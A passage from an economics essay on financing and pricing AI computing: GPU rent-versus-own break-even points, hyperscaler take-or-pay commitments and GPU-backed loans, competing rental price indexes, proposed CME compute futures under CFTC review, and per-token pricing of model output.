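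The table also makes owning look slightly better than it is. It holds the rent at $3.00 throughout, although a GPU in its fifth year competes with much better ones and will probably rent for less. The owner bears that loss of value, while a renter on short terms pays for it only through the margin in the price.

### The provider's side of the rule

The provider breaks even at the same ratio, K/p. It pays K for every calendar hour and collects p only for the hours it rents out, so with K at $2.42 and p at $3.00 it loses money unless customers rent more than 81 per cent of its hours. On-demand customers pay the 58-cent difference for the right to stop renting at any time.

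Reaching 81 per cent is hard. Even DeepSeek, with two very popular models, averaged 82 per cent of its peak. A provider with fewer or less regular customers has to fill its quiet hours with low-priced work that can wait, charge more than $3.00, or get customers to promise payment in advance.

Lenders prefer providers whose customers have committed to future rentals. A provider that borrows billions of dollars to buy GPUs will repay the loan from rental income, so the lender wants to know who will rent the GPUs. On-demand customers offer little security because they can leave at any time.

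### Capacity that is rented on paper

In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. If a company signs for a GPU at $2.50 an hour for three years, an idle hour costs it $2.50 and a busy hour costs nothing extra, just as if it owned the chip. The $2.50 becomes the company's own K, and the company again bears the risk of idleness.

A buyer that commits to renting a GPU for three years differs from an owner only in that it can return the chip at the end, whatever the chip is then worth. Some large companies give up even that protection by adding a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the equipment is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of the term. A company that signs both the rental commitment and the guarantee has taken on nearly all the risks of ownership.

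In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle and found more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The companies had also signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started. None of these commitments appear as debt on their balance sheets. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the debt that does appear there to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

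The $3 trillion is an undiscounted total of the most the companies could have to pay over many years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that it consists mostly of their own leases and orders, with guarantees for other companies making up about 4 per cent. Much of it is therefore ordinary forward buying, and some of that is for chips and parts, not rented computing time. But for the rented portion, the filings support the point about take-or-pay, because the largest users have promised to pay for years of capacity that they don't yet need and may never use.

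Smaller AI companies can't make such promises credibly because they may not survive to honour them, so they rely on the credit of larger companies. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the developers of the most advanced models get access to infrastructure through the balance sheets of the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest clouds. The chip maker Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, and OpenAI agreed in return to install only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors adds that the guarantee pays out if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments, takes effect as each lease starts, and shrinks over 20 years. If demand from OpenAI's customers falls short, Nvidia could therefore bear part of the loss.

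### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their businesses bring in for the first time. According to Kutler, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-exposed hyperscalers worldwide will spend $1.019 trillion that year.

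Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts $10.3 trillion of investment across the whole United States from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms took. The forecast assumes that projects now in the pipeline get built, which in many places depends on finding enough electricity.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for most of this themselves. Now outsiders own more of the equipment. Developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms put up part of the money for a data centre and borrow the rest from banks, bond buyers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The lenders are persuaded by the long lease that a hyperscaler signs.

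Loans secured on GPUs follow the same pattern. In December 2026 CoreWeave was raising a six-year loan of $4.3 billion against its contract to supply computing to Meta. According to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the interest rate is 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate and lenders buy the loan at a small discount, which gives them a yield of at least 7.6 per cent. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16 per cent at the time. All three main rating agencies rate the company itself below investment grade, and many cautious investors don't lend below that grade.

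Meta's contract and the loan's structure explain the gap. 中财网's *CoreWeave借Meta芯片抵押获43亿低息贷款 避开垃圾评级高成本* (2026) describes the terms. A separate legal entity borrows the money, draws it from a supervised account to buy Nvidia GPUs for a data centre in Georgia, and repays it from what Meta pays under the contract. Lenders rely on Meta's credit and the chips, so the loan was expected to earn an investment-grade rating. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that orders for the $4.3 billion loan had passed $8 billion by the time CoreWeave set the terms.

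Meta's promise moves CoreWeave from the table's 16 per cent column to its 7.6 per cent column. If all the money were borrowed and the GPUs lasted five years, K would fall from $3.10 to $2.42 an hour. A provider with only on-demand customers would have to borrow at a rate nearer 16 per cent. This pushes providers to sell their capacity in advance to a few large customers, which leaves less for anyone who wants to pay by the hour.

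Some loans match their contracts less closely. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion facility in August 2026 that runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal instalments over five years, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. It would then have to find new customers for three-year-old GPUs at the market rate.

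Other providers have the opposite mismatch and must refinance long before their machines have earned back their cost. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius, a rival of CoreWeave, took a 364-day loan from Citi in the autumn of 2026. Its next lender will set the terms for financing equipment that Nebius has already bought.

Raising the interest rate by one percentage point adds about 8 cents an hour to K in the five-year case, whereas shortening a GPU's useful life from five years to four adds 39 cents. Whether these loans are safe therefore depends mainly on how long a GPU keeps earning money.

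### How long a GPU earns money

The large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years, meaning they spread the cost over that period in their accounts. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic and that the longer period inflates profits. For the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, depreciation is $0.93 billion a year with a six-year life and $1.87 billion a year with a three-year life. The cash spent is the same, but the higher charge reduces reported profit.

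In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) is pessimistic about loans backed by GPUs, describing the chips as collateral "with a short clock". The argument that GPUs have a short economic life rests on how fast chips improve. If a new chip does the same work for far less money, customers won't pay the old rent for the old one, even though it still works.

There is also evidence for a longer life. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Six years later, according to Kutler, the exchange Kalshi was still publishing forward prices for renting one, and the data company Silicon Data had an index of its rent. So a six-year-old GPU can still earn rent, but a lender needs to know how much. The evidence also comes from a period when GPUs were scarce and even old ones were in demand.

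Both sides may be right in different places, because when an owner should retire a GPU depends on whether the site has spare power. If it does, an old GPU is worth running as long as its rent covers the electricity, which is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the example above. If it doesn't, the old GPU uses power that a new one could use. A new GPU that rents for $3.00 an hour and costs $1.88 an hour in equipment leaves $1.12. It draws 2.4 kilowatts, so that is about 47 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an old GPU that brings in less than this should be replaced. Power is hard to get at many sites, so some owners may scrap chips that would be worth keeping elsewhere.

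Chip makers have also taken on part of this risk. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings, notes that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of the GPUs that secure their customers' loans. This reassures lenders, but the guarantee is worth least in a glut, when lenders would need it because used GPUs had become cheap and GPU makers would be less able to honor it because sales of new ones had fallen.

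### Does the risk spread or pile up?

In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England acknowledged that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had been resilient. But it called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area had become more likely to spread to others. In circular financing, a company invests in its own customers or guarantees their loans, and the customers spend the money on its products.

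The Bank of England expects bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all borrowing by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Fed reports a higher share, 31 per cent, because it counts everyone who borrows for advanced computing and excludes financial companies from the total. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. This figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX and is not an estimate of losses, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

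Someone who thinks the system works well can point to the gap between 7.6 and 16 per cent. Meta knows more about its future need for computing than any bank does, so it makes sense for Meta to carry the risk that demand falls short. Insurers have money to invest for decades and no use for GPUs, and the lease gives them a suitable investment. The start-up that rents by the hour carries none of this risk. On this view, each party holds the risk it is best placed to judge, and total commitments are large only because the investment is large. Most of the companies making these commitments are also among the most profitable in the world.

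Moving the risks may not have made them independent. Pooling works for lenders as it does for machines, so losses on a hundred loans to unrelated borrowers tend to average out. But if all the repayments ultimately come from half a dozen tenants, the lender is in effect exposed to only half a dozen borrowers, and if those tenants are all counting on the same growth in AI revenue, its risk is close to that of a single loan. Borrowing through separate companies can also put a lot of debt on a single data centre while the hyperscaler's own accounts look sound, which is why Van Nieuwerburgh describes these arrangements as transforming risk without eliminating it.

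Outsiders cannot easily check which view is closer to the truth. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. It also found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, utilities and the vehicles that finance them. Barr warned that investors may sell everything at once when they can't tell where the losses are. In the autumn of 2026, 87 per cent of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in May.

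On this evidence, efficiency explains well why the contracts exist, but the worry about concentration is a better guide to what would happen if AI revenue fell short. A shortfall would probably not ruin the hyperscalers, which have other businesses. It would hurt those who counted on renting out the same GPUs a second time, such as the lenders on CoreWeave's five-year facility, whose three-year contracts begin to expire around 2029. If GPU rents are low by then, small firms that pay by the hour will benefit immediately, provided their suppliers are still in business.

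## Trading computing time as a commodity

According to premise 4, market prices send capacity to its best use. This requires a price to mean the same thing to every buyer. If wheat of the same grade costs more in one town than in another, millers buy in the cheaper town until the gap shrinks to about the cost of transport. A firm that sees GPUs at $3 an hour from one seller and $4 from another can't act on the gap so easily, because the sellers may be offering different services.

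### What makes a good fungible

A good is fungible when buyers do not care which seller's unit they receive. Few goods start out fungible. One farmer's wheat is damper than another's, and grain became interchangeable only after merchants agreed on grades, paid inspectors to check loads and fixed discounts for poorer ones. To become fungible, computing time similarly needs a written description of the unit, a cheap way to check that the seller delivered it, and accepted price adjustments for units that differ from the standard.

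Several firms have now described the computing time they price. *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft by CF Benchmarks, which calculates reference prices for financial products, uses one hour of on-demand rental of one Nvidia H100 as its unit. It counts only the SXM version, which plugs into a board that links several GPUs at high speed. According to 吳's *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026), Platts, the part of S&P Global that publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, began 16 daily price assessments in December 2026. They cover four Nvidia chips, on-demand and interruptible rental, and prices per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

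Differences between chips are the easiest to describe but are still hard to price. On 21 November 2026, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page listed hourly rents, from oldest to newest, of $1.64 for Nvidia's A100, $3.10 for the H100, $6.94 for the B200 and $7.59 for the B300. Refiners roughly agree on the discount for poorer crude oil, but GPUs have no single exchange rate because their relative speed depends on the job. At those rents, a B200 is a better buy than an H100 only if it does the job at least 2.24 times as fast. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), H100s can still be the best value for training, while some large models that answer users run best on the newest linked systems.

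Network links matter because training a large model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange results. Sixty-four GPUs on one fast network are worth more than 64 scattered ones, and harder to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Location matters to a hospital that must keep patient records in its own country, and to anyone whose data is already stored in another company's cloud. Reliability matters most for long jobs, since a training run can lose hours of work when a machine fails or is reclaimed.

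The length of the commitment can change the price as much as the chip does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the annual revenue per megawatt of capacity that data-centre companies disclose. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If each GPU uses 2.4 kilowatts, as in the campus described earlier, a megawatt runs about 417 GPUs. The short contracts then work out to roughly $11 per GPU-hour and the long ones to between $2.70 and $5.10. Timing explains part of the gap, since the lowest figure comes from a contract that Microsoft signed with the data-centre company IREN in late 2025, before rents rose.

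A longer commitment does not always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data's forward estimates put some long contracts above the on-demand rate, because companies were paying extra to be sure of having chips later.

Storage links a commodity's present and future prices, but GPU-hours cannot be stored. If wheat costs $200 a tonne today and storing it for six months costs $10 including interest, wheat for delivery in six months should not sell for much more than $210, because a merchant could buy it now, store it and deliver it at a profit. Merchants cannot do this with GPU-hours, so today's price for next June's GPU-hours depends on what traders expect and what they will pay to avoid risk. This does not rule out trading, since electricity is also hard to store and has large futures markets. But GPU-hours are less uniform than grid electricity, which is the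 same whoever generated it.

### One chip, several prices

The market price of a GPU depends on which rentals are counted, and publishers count different ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two October measures, one of them limited to "neoclouds", firms whose main business is renting out GPUs. For November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rents for two newer chips. The table shows these rents one week earlier, calculated from the reported weekly changes, to match the date of Silicon Data's figures.

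| Chip | Date in 2026 | What the figure measures | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 October | Completed rentals at neoclouds | 2.74 |
| H100 | 12–16 October | Median of 36 advertised on-demand rates | 3.53 |
| H100 | 21 November | Silicon Data index | 3.10 |
| B200 | 21 November | Silicon Data index | 6.94 |
| B200 | 21 November | Implied rent | about 9.09 |
| B300 | 21 November | Silicon Data index | 7.59 |
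| B300 | 21 November | Implied rent | about 11.51 |

In October the advertised H100 rate was 29 per cent above the rate neocloud customers paid. On one day in November the two rates for a B300 differed by 52 per cent. The same price could look like an overcharge or a bargain, depending on which rate a firm compared it with.

Some of the spread comes from how index makers select and weight prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* takes at most one price an hour from each provider and gives the hyperscalers extra weight. CF Benchmarks leaves the hyperscalers out and counts every listing equally, so a provider with many listings has more influence than one with few, up to a cap of 25 per cent. Both choices are defensible, because a start-up that rents from a neocloud and a bank whose systems all run at Amazon face different prices, and an average of the two would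 not match what either pays.

Rules that protect an index from errors can also make it miss real changes. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, a provider whose average price jumps by more than 33 per cent drops out of the calculation, and returns only when it is within 30 per cent of the median of the others. Suppose all providers charge $3.00 and one sells out and raises its price to $4.20. The index excludes the new price until the others' median reaches about $3.23. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand providers often hold their rates for a long time, then change them in one step when their machines have filled up or emptied.

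### Rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record of rents is the one SemiAnalysis keeps for the H100. The table shows its composite index, which blends prices from many clouds, beside the range of prices for one-year contracts. The range covers the middle half of prices in a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
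| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

Rents fell for more than two years. The composite dropped by 57 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 to $1.70. Providers had plenty of GPUs and cut prices to keep them in use before newer chips arrived. Most people in the business expected the H100 to get even cheaper once the B200 was widely available.

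The rent for one-year contracts rose 38 per cent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents that carry out long tasks, from image and video generation, and from models that anyone can download and run. Supply tightened at the same time. Memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres.

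The composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same five months, so anyone relying on it would have missed the rise. SemiAnalysis explains elsewhere that companies rent most GPUs on private contracts of six months or longer, and that posted prices often lag those contracts.

Rents for newer chips rose faster. The venture investor Tunguz, quoting an index from the compute-trading company Ornn, put the B200 at $2.31 in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later. Silicon Data's November figure of $6.94 comes from a different index and isn't directly comparable, but the increase is too large to be explained by the difference in method. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. In the week to 28 November, implied rents fell for the B300 but rose for the H100, H200 and B200.

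These higher rents make owning worthwhile at lower levels of use. When a B300 rented for $3.00 an hour, owning one was cheaper only if it was in use more than 81 per cent of the time. At $7.59 an hour, with the same cost of ownership, the threshold is 32 per cent. Costlier servers raise it, but only to 48 per cent if ownership costs half as much again. Paying by the hour was supposed to lower start-up costs for small firms, but those that did so faced the full increase in rents.

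The episode also casts doubt on premise 4. If price rations a good, a buyer who values it more can get it by paying more. From February 2026, however, SemiAnalysis' table lists on-demand H100s as sold out, and customers who had on-demand machines kept them. Providers chose customers who would pay more in advance and sign for longer, which tends to favour firms with money over firms with a good use for the chip. Price still allocated some capacity, as customers competed to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon and some renters sublet parts of their clusters. But much of the capacity stayed with customers who already had it.

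### How Amazon set its spot prices

Amazon has rented out spare machines at changing prices since 2009. Under its original rules, customers bid the most they would pay for an hour. Those who bid high enough received machines and all paid the same "spot" price. When that price rose above a customer's bid, Amazon took the machine back. Amazon published the price but not its method of setting it.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) concluded from published price histories, in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, that the spot price was usually a hidden minimum set by Amazon, although many researchers had assumed that bids determined it. Prices for many kinds of machine, measured as a share of the on-demand price, moved within much the same narrow band, even though demand for a small machine in Ireland has little reason to resemble demand for a large one in California.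 A model in which Amazon's minimum varied at random inside the band could reproduce the histories. They concluded that bids moved the price only in the rarer periods when it rose above the band.

That is an inference from outside, but it fits a wide range of machines, so a customer who postponed a job because the price had gone up may have been reacting to a random number. The scheme still filled spare machines and gave a large discount to customers whose work could be interrupted, though it didn't need bids to set the price to do either.

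Amazon dropped bidding for spot machines in late 2017. Spot prices now move gradually with longer trends in supply and demand, which makes them easier to plan around, but they reflect short-term demand less closely. When Amazon runs short of capacity, it reclaims machines with little warning, which partly rations them as a higher price would in an auction.

### Google's auction for its own clusters

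*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* describes a simulated clock auction that Google ran among its own teams. Each team submits the bundles of processors, memory and disk it would accept and the most it would pay. A program starts each resource pool at its reserve price and raises the price of any pool where demand exceeds supply. As prices rise, each team switches to the cheapest bundle it would accept or drops out. The auction ends when no pool is oversubscribed, and all teams pay the same rate within a pool.

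Suppose that two teams each want 50 machines at site A, which has 50 free, while site B has 100. The auction starts at 2 credits per machine at A and 1 at B. The first team must use A, but the second would move to B if it saved 2 credits per machine. When the price at A reaches 3, the second team moves and the auction ends, without an administrator having to find out which team could move more easily.

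The experiment worked largely as intended, and teams moved from congested pools to emptier ones. But some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were, because rebuilding their software for other machines would have cost more. These premiums show how far the pools were from being interchangeable, even within one company. Pools owned by different companies are likely to be even less interchangeable.

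In 2005, Shneidman and colleagues listed conditions that markets of this kind would need. Computers had to be able to divide a machine and guarantee each buyer a share. Users had to predict what their programs would need, put a value on it and keep bidding without spending too much time on it. Renting out whole GPUs avoids much of the problem of dividing machines and guaranteeing shares, and in Google's newer marketplace an algorithm does the bidding. Prediction remains a weakness, as the time estimates at Princeton showed, and it is hard for users to value the next hour of computing when they don't know how long a job will take.

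### Exchanges that closed

In 2013 Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, announced a joint venture with Zimory, a Berlin software firm, to run a marketplace where companies could buy computing and storage from many providers in standard units. The marketplace, Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, opened in 2015 and closed the following year because it attracted too little trade.

The standard units let buyers compare offers but did not make it easy to switch between them. The largest cloud companies did not sell in that market, and their customers had often built software around services that only one company offered. Cloud prices at the time were also mostly falling, through cuts the providers announced, so few buyers had a reason to follow a live price or protect themselves against price changes. In 2014 CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange, agreed to develop a market in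 cloud capacity with 6fusion, a small firm that had its own unit of measurement, but this did not lead to a lasting market either.

Two of those conditions have changed. Dozens of firms now rent out the same few models of Nvidia chip, which makes their offers much easier to compare than the cloud packages of 2015. Rental prices also now change enough to ruin a budget.

### A futures contract on rent

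A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) proposed contracts on the H100 and B200 GPUs, to start trading on 5 October 2026 subject to the regulator's review. According to CME Group's announcement (2026), each contract represents a month's rent of one GPU, priced using Silicon Data's indexes. A month counts as 730 hours, one-twelfth of a year.

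The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers a GPU. One side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the average of the index. This avoids arguments over whether one seller's GPU is as good as another's, but it makes the settlement depend entirely on the index.

Suppose that a company will need 100 GPUs next month, or 73,000 GPU-hours, and fears that rents will rise. It buys 100 contracts at $3, which corresponds to a budget of $219,000. The index then averages $4. The contracts pay

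100 × 730 × ($4 − $3) = $73,000.

If the company's own supplier also charges $4, the rent is $292,000, and the payment reduces the company's cost to $219,000, as planned. If the supplier charges $4.50, the rent is $328,500 and the company's cost after the payment is $255,500, which is $36,500 more than planned.

The risk of such a shortfall is called basis risk. If F is the price in the contract, A the average of the index and S the supplier's price, a fully hedged buyer pays, per hour,

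F + (S − A).

The contract removes the risk from changes in A but leaves the risk from changes in the gap between S and A. The company can lose money on this gap whether prices rise or fall. Suppose the index falls to $2 while the supplier holds its list price at $3, as on-demand providers often do. The company pays $3 in rent and loses $1 on the contract, so each hour costs $4. Without the hedge, it would have paid $3.

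How much a hedge helps depends on the correlation ρ between changes in the hedger's own price and changes in the index. With the best number of contracts, the hedge leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the original standard deviation, which is 44 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and 87 per cent at 0.5. The published indexes disagree with one another, which suggests that many firms would have a correlation closer to 0.5 than they might hope.

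A provider that rents out B300s and fears falling rents might sell B200 futures, since CME plans none for the B300. In the week to 28 November, the implied rent of the B300 fell by about 66 cents an hour, while that of the B200 rose by about 43 cents. If the futures had followed the implied rents, the provider would have lost money on both the chips and the futures, and the hedge would have increased its loss by about 65 per cent.

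EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that in October the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, proposed futures on token prices as well as on GPU rents. Token futures could suit a company that buys model output but doesn't rent chips, though their basis risk might be worse. Silicon Data's token index weights prices by use, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models even if no seller has changed a price. It fell from 79 to 65 cents per million tokens in the week to 21 November. A company that had bought futures on that index and stuck with one model at an unchanged price would have lost money on the futures and saved nothing on its tokens.

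### The regulator's review

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had not approved CME's contracts by mid-November 2026. *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) had reported that approval would not come in time for the October launch. The CFTC then extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and a wider consultation on compute derivatives it had opened in August. That consultation drew more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

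*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why CME's contracts needed a long review when the exchange Kalshi already offered something similar. Other exchanges also have plans, including Intercontinental Exchange, which is working with Ornn. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) describes Ornn's response to the CFTC, which asked the regulator to apply existing law flexibly while keeping its protections against manipulation.

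*Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the consultation, sets out the CFTC's doubts. The CFTC's preliminary view is that most of this market, by value, consists of privately negotiated deals, that a few large firms may have pricing power, and that computing time may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough for futures. American exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation. The CFTC also asked whether to permit a contract whose settlement price comes from data it cannot check.

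A provider could manipulate an index of posted rates by raising its own list price. Under the rules in CF Benchmarks' draft, which CME's contracts do not use, a provider with the maximum weight of 25 per cent could raise its price by 30 per cent without tripping the filter for sudden jumps. This would raise an index of $3.00 by about 22 cents. If the provider held 1,000 contracts and kept the price up for the month, it would gain about $164,000. It would normally lose customers by doing this, but a provider that has already rented out all its machines loses nothing. The limit on each provider's weight makes manipulation less profitable but does not prevent it, and the provider could always buy more contracts unless the exchange capped its holdings.

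An index of completed rentals is harder to manipulate than one of quoted prices, because someone has to pay the false price, but it depends on firms sharing private data. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, and Bank of America and Citi have invested in it, so companies that might trade GPU futures have a stake in the company that calculates the settlement price. Exchanges can manage such conflicts of interest with published methods and outside oversight, provided that someone can see the underlying deals.

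The case for trading computing time does not depend on a perfect price index. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, argues that two companies could pay very different prices for the same GPU capacity without knowing which had the better deal. A public price gives both a reference for bargaining, even if neither trades futures. Forward prices would also show builders whether traders expect a shortage or a glut in two years, when data centres ordered today start operating. Data-centre owners lose when rents fall and AI companies lose when they rise, so each has reason to sell the other protection against price changes.

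The biggest AI companies already protect themselves with long contracts that include the GPUs, whereas a cash-settled future pays only money. A small firm that held futures in March 2026 would have received money while every on-demand GPU it could afford stayed sold out. It would also have needed cash during the contract, because futures exchanges collect losses daily, and a dip in the index early in the month could require a payment weeks before the GPUs had earned any money. On CME's terms the smallest hedge covers one GPU for a month, so contract size would not keep small firms out. Their main problems would be having enough cash to cover daily losses and the difference between their supplier's price and the index.

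The contracts suit lenders better. A bank with loans secured by GPUs at many providers is exposed to the general level of rents and does not need the chips themselves, so an index works well for it, and much of the basis risk averages out across its borrowers. CoreWeave's August loan outlasts its customer contracts by about two years, so the protection would have to cover 2030 and 2031. Trading in a new futures market is usually concentrated in contracts for the next few months, and someone would have to be willing to quote a price for a B200 that will be about six years old by then.

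## Selling model output by the token

Many firms that use AI buy model output by the token and never rent a GPU, so GPU rental prices affect them only through token prices. Tokens have published prices and dozens of sellers, and the record of what people paid is the best evidence so far on premise 5, that competition passes savings to buyers.

### The bill for one call

Developers refer to each request to a model as a call. The seller charges one rate for the tokens the customer sends (the input) and another for those in the model's answer (the output). A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same rates for its strongest generally available model.

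Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a model can process the whole input in one pass but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for this text as output even if they never see it, so two questions of the same length can differ greatly in price.

Input that the model has read recently is much cheaper. Suppose a software company's assistant answers questions using a 20,000-token manual, which must be sent with every question. OpenAI will store the processed manual and charge $0.40 per million tokens, instead of $8, each time the model reuses it.

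| Part of the call | Tokens | Cost without reuse | Cost with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20,000 | $0.160 | $0.008 |
| Question | 500 | $0.004 | $0.004 |
| Answer, including private working | 1,000 | $0.040 | $0.040 |
| Total | 21,500 | $0.204 | $0.052 |

Storing the manual for half an hour costs $10 per million tokens, so the first call comes to $0.244. A hundred questions within that half-hour cost $5.39 with reuse and $20.40 without. The discount also gives the customer a reason to stay with the seller for a while, because a rival would charge the full rate to process the manual.

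Some charges don't depend on tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's price list both show a charge of $10 per thousand web searches. Both companies also add 10 per cent for processing in a chosen region on their newer models, a fixed adjustment like the discounts for damp wheat.

### Why tokens are not interchangeable

There is no such adjustment for differences between models. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who chooses on price per token alone will usually choose badly, for two reasons.

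Models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. If a model priced at $10 per million tokens uses 1,000 tokens on a problem, the answer costs 1 cent. If a model priced at $2 per million writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning on the same problem, the answer costs 1.6 cents.

Mistakes usually matter more than the model's price. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per task and gets half its tasks right, an expensive one costs 10 cents and gets 95 per cent right, and each failure takes $5 of an employee's time to fix. The cheap model then costs an average of $2.51 per task and the expensive one $0.35. When nobody fixes the failures, as in sorting millions of product reviews, the cheap model is clearly the better choice.

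Buyers also cannot store or resell tokens, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). A customer who gets a low price therefore cannot buy extra tokens and sell them to a customer who is charged more, the kind of trade that evens out prices in a commodity market.

### Makers, hosts and routers

Three kinds of company sell model output. The makers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their models' weights secret and decide who may run them. Some also sell through the large clouds, usually at the same price everywhere. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July 2026, Amazon's cloud, AWS, made the same cut that day, according to its *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

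Hosts such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A host needs AI chips and good software but usually not the model maker's permission, so several hosts can compete to sell the same model's output.

Routers connect buyers to the other sellers. OpenRouter, the largest, gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, so they can switch models with a small change to their program instead of a new contract. It adds a 5.5 per cent fee when a customer buys credit. A buyer can ask for the cheapest host, the fastest, or a balance of the two. Hosts sometimes compete on speed alone. OpenRouter's *GPT-5.6 Terra* page lists two hosts that both charge $2 for input and $12 for output, but one produces 37 tokens a second and the other 100.

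OpenRouter's market comes closest to being open among those examined so far. Nearly anyone can buy, prices are visible and switching is easy, but one company owns the market and sets the commission.

### What the OpenRouter record contains

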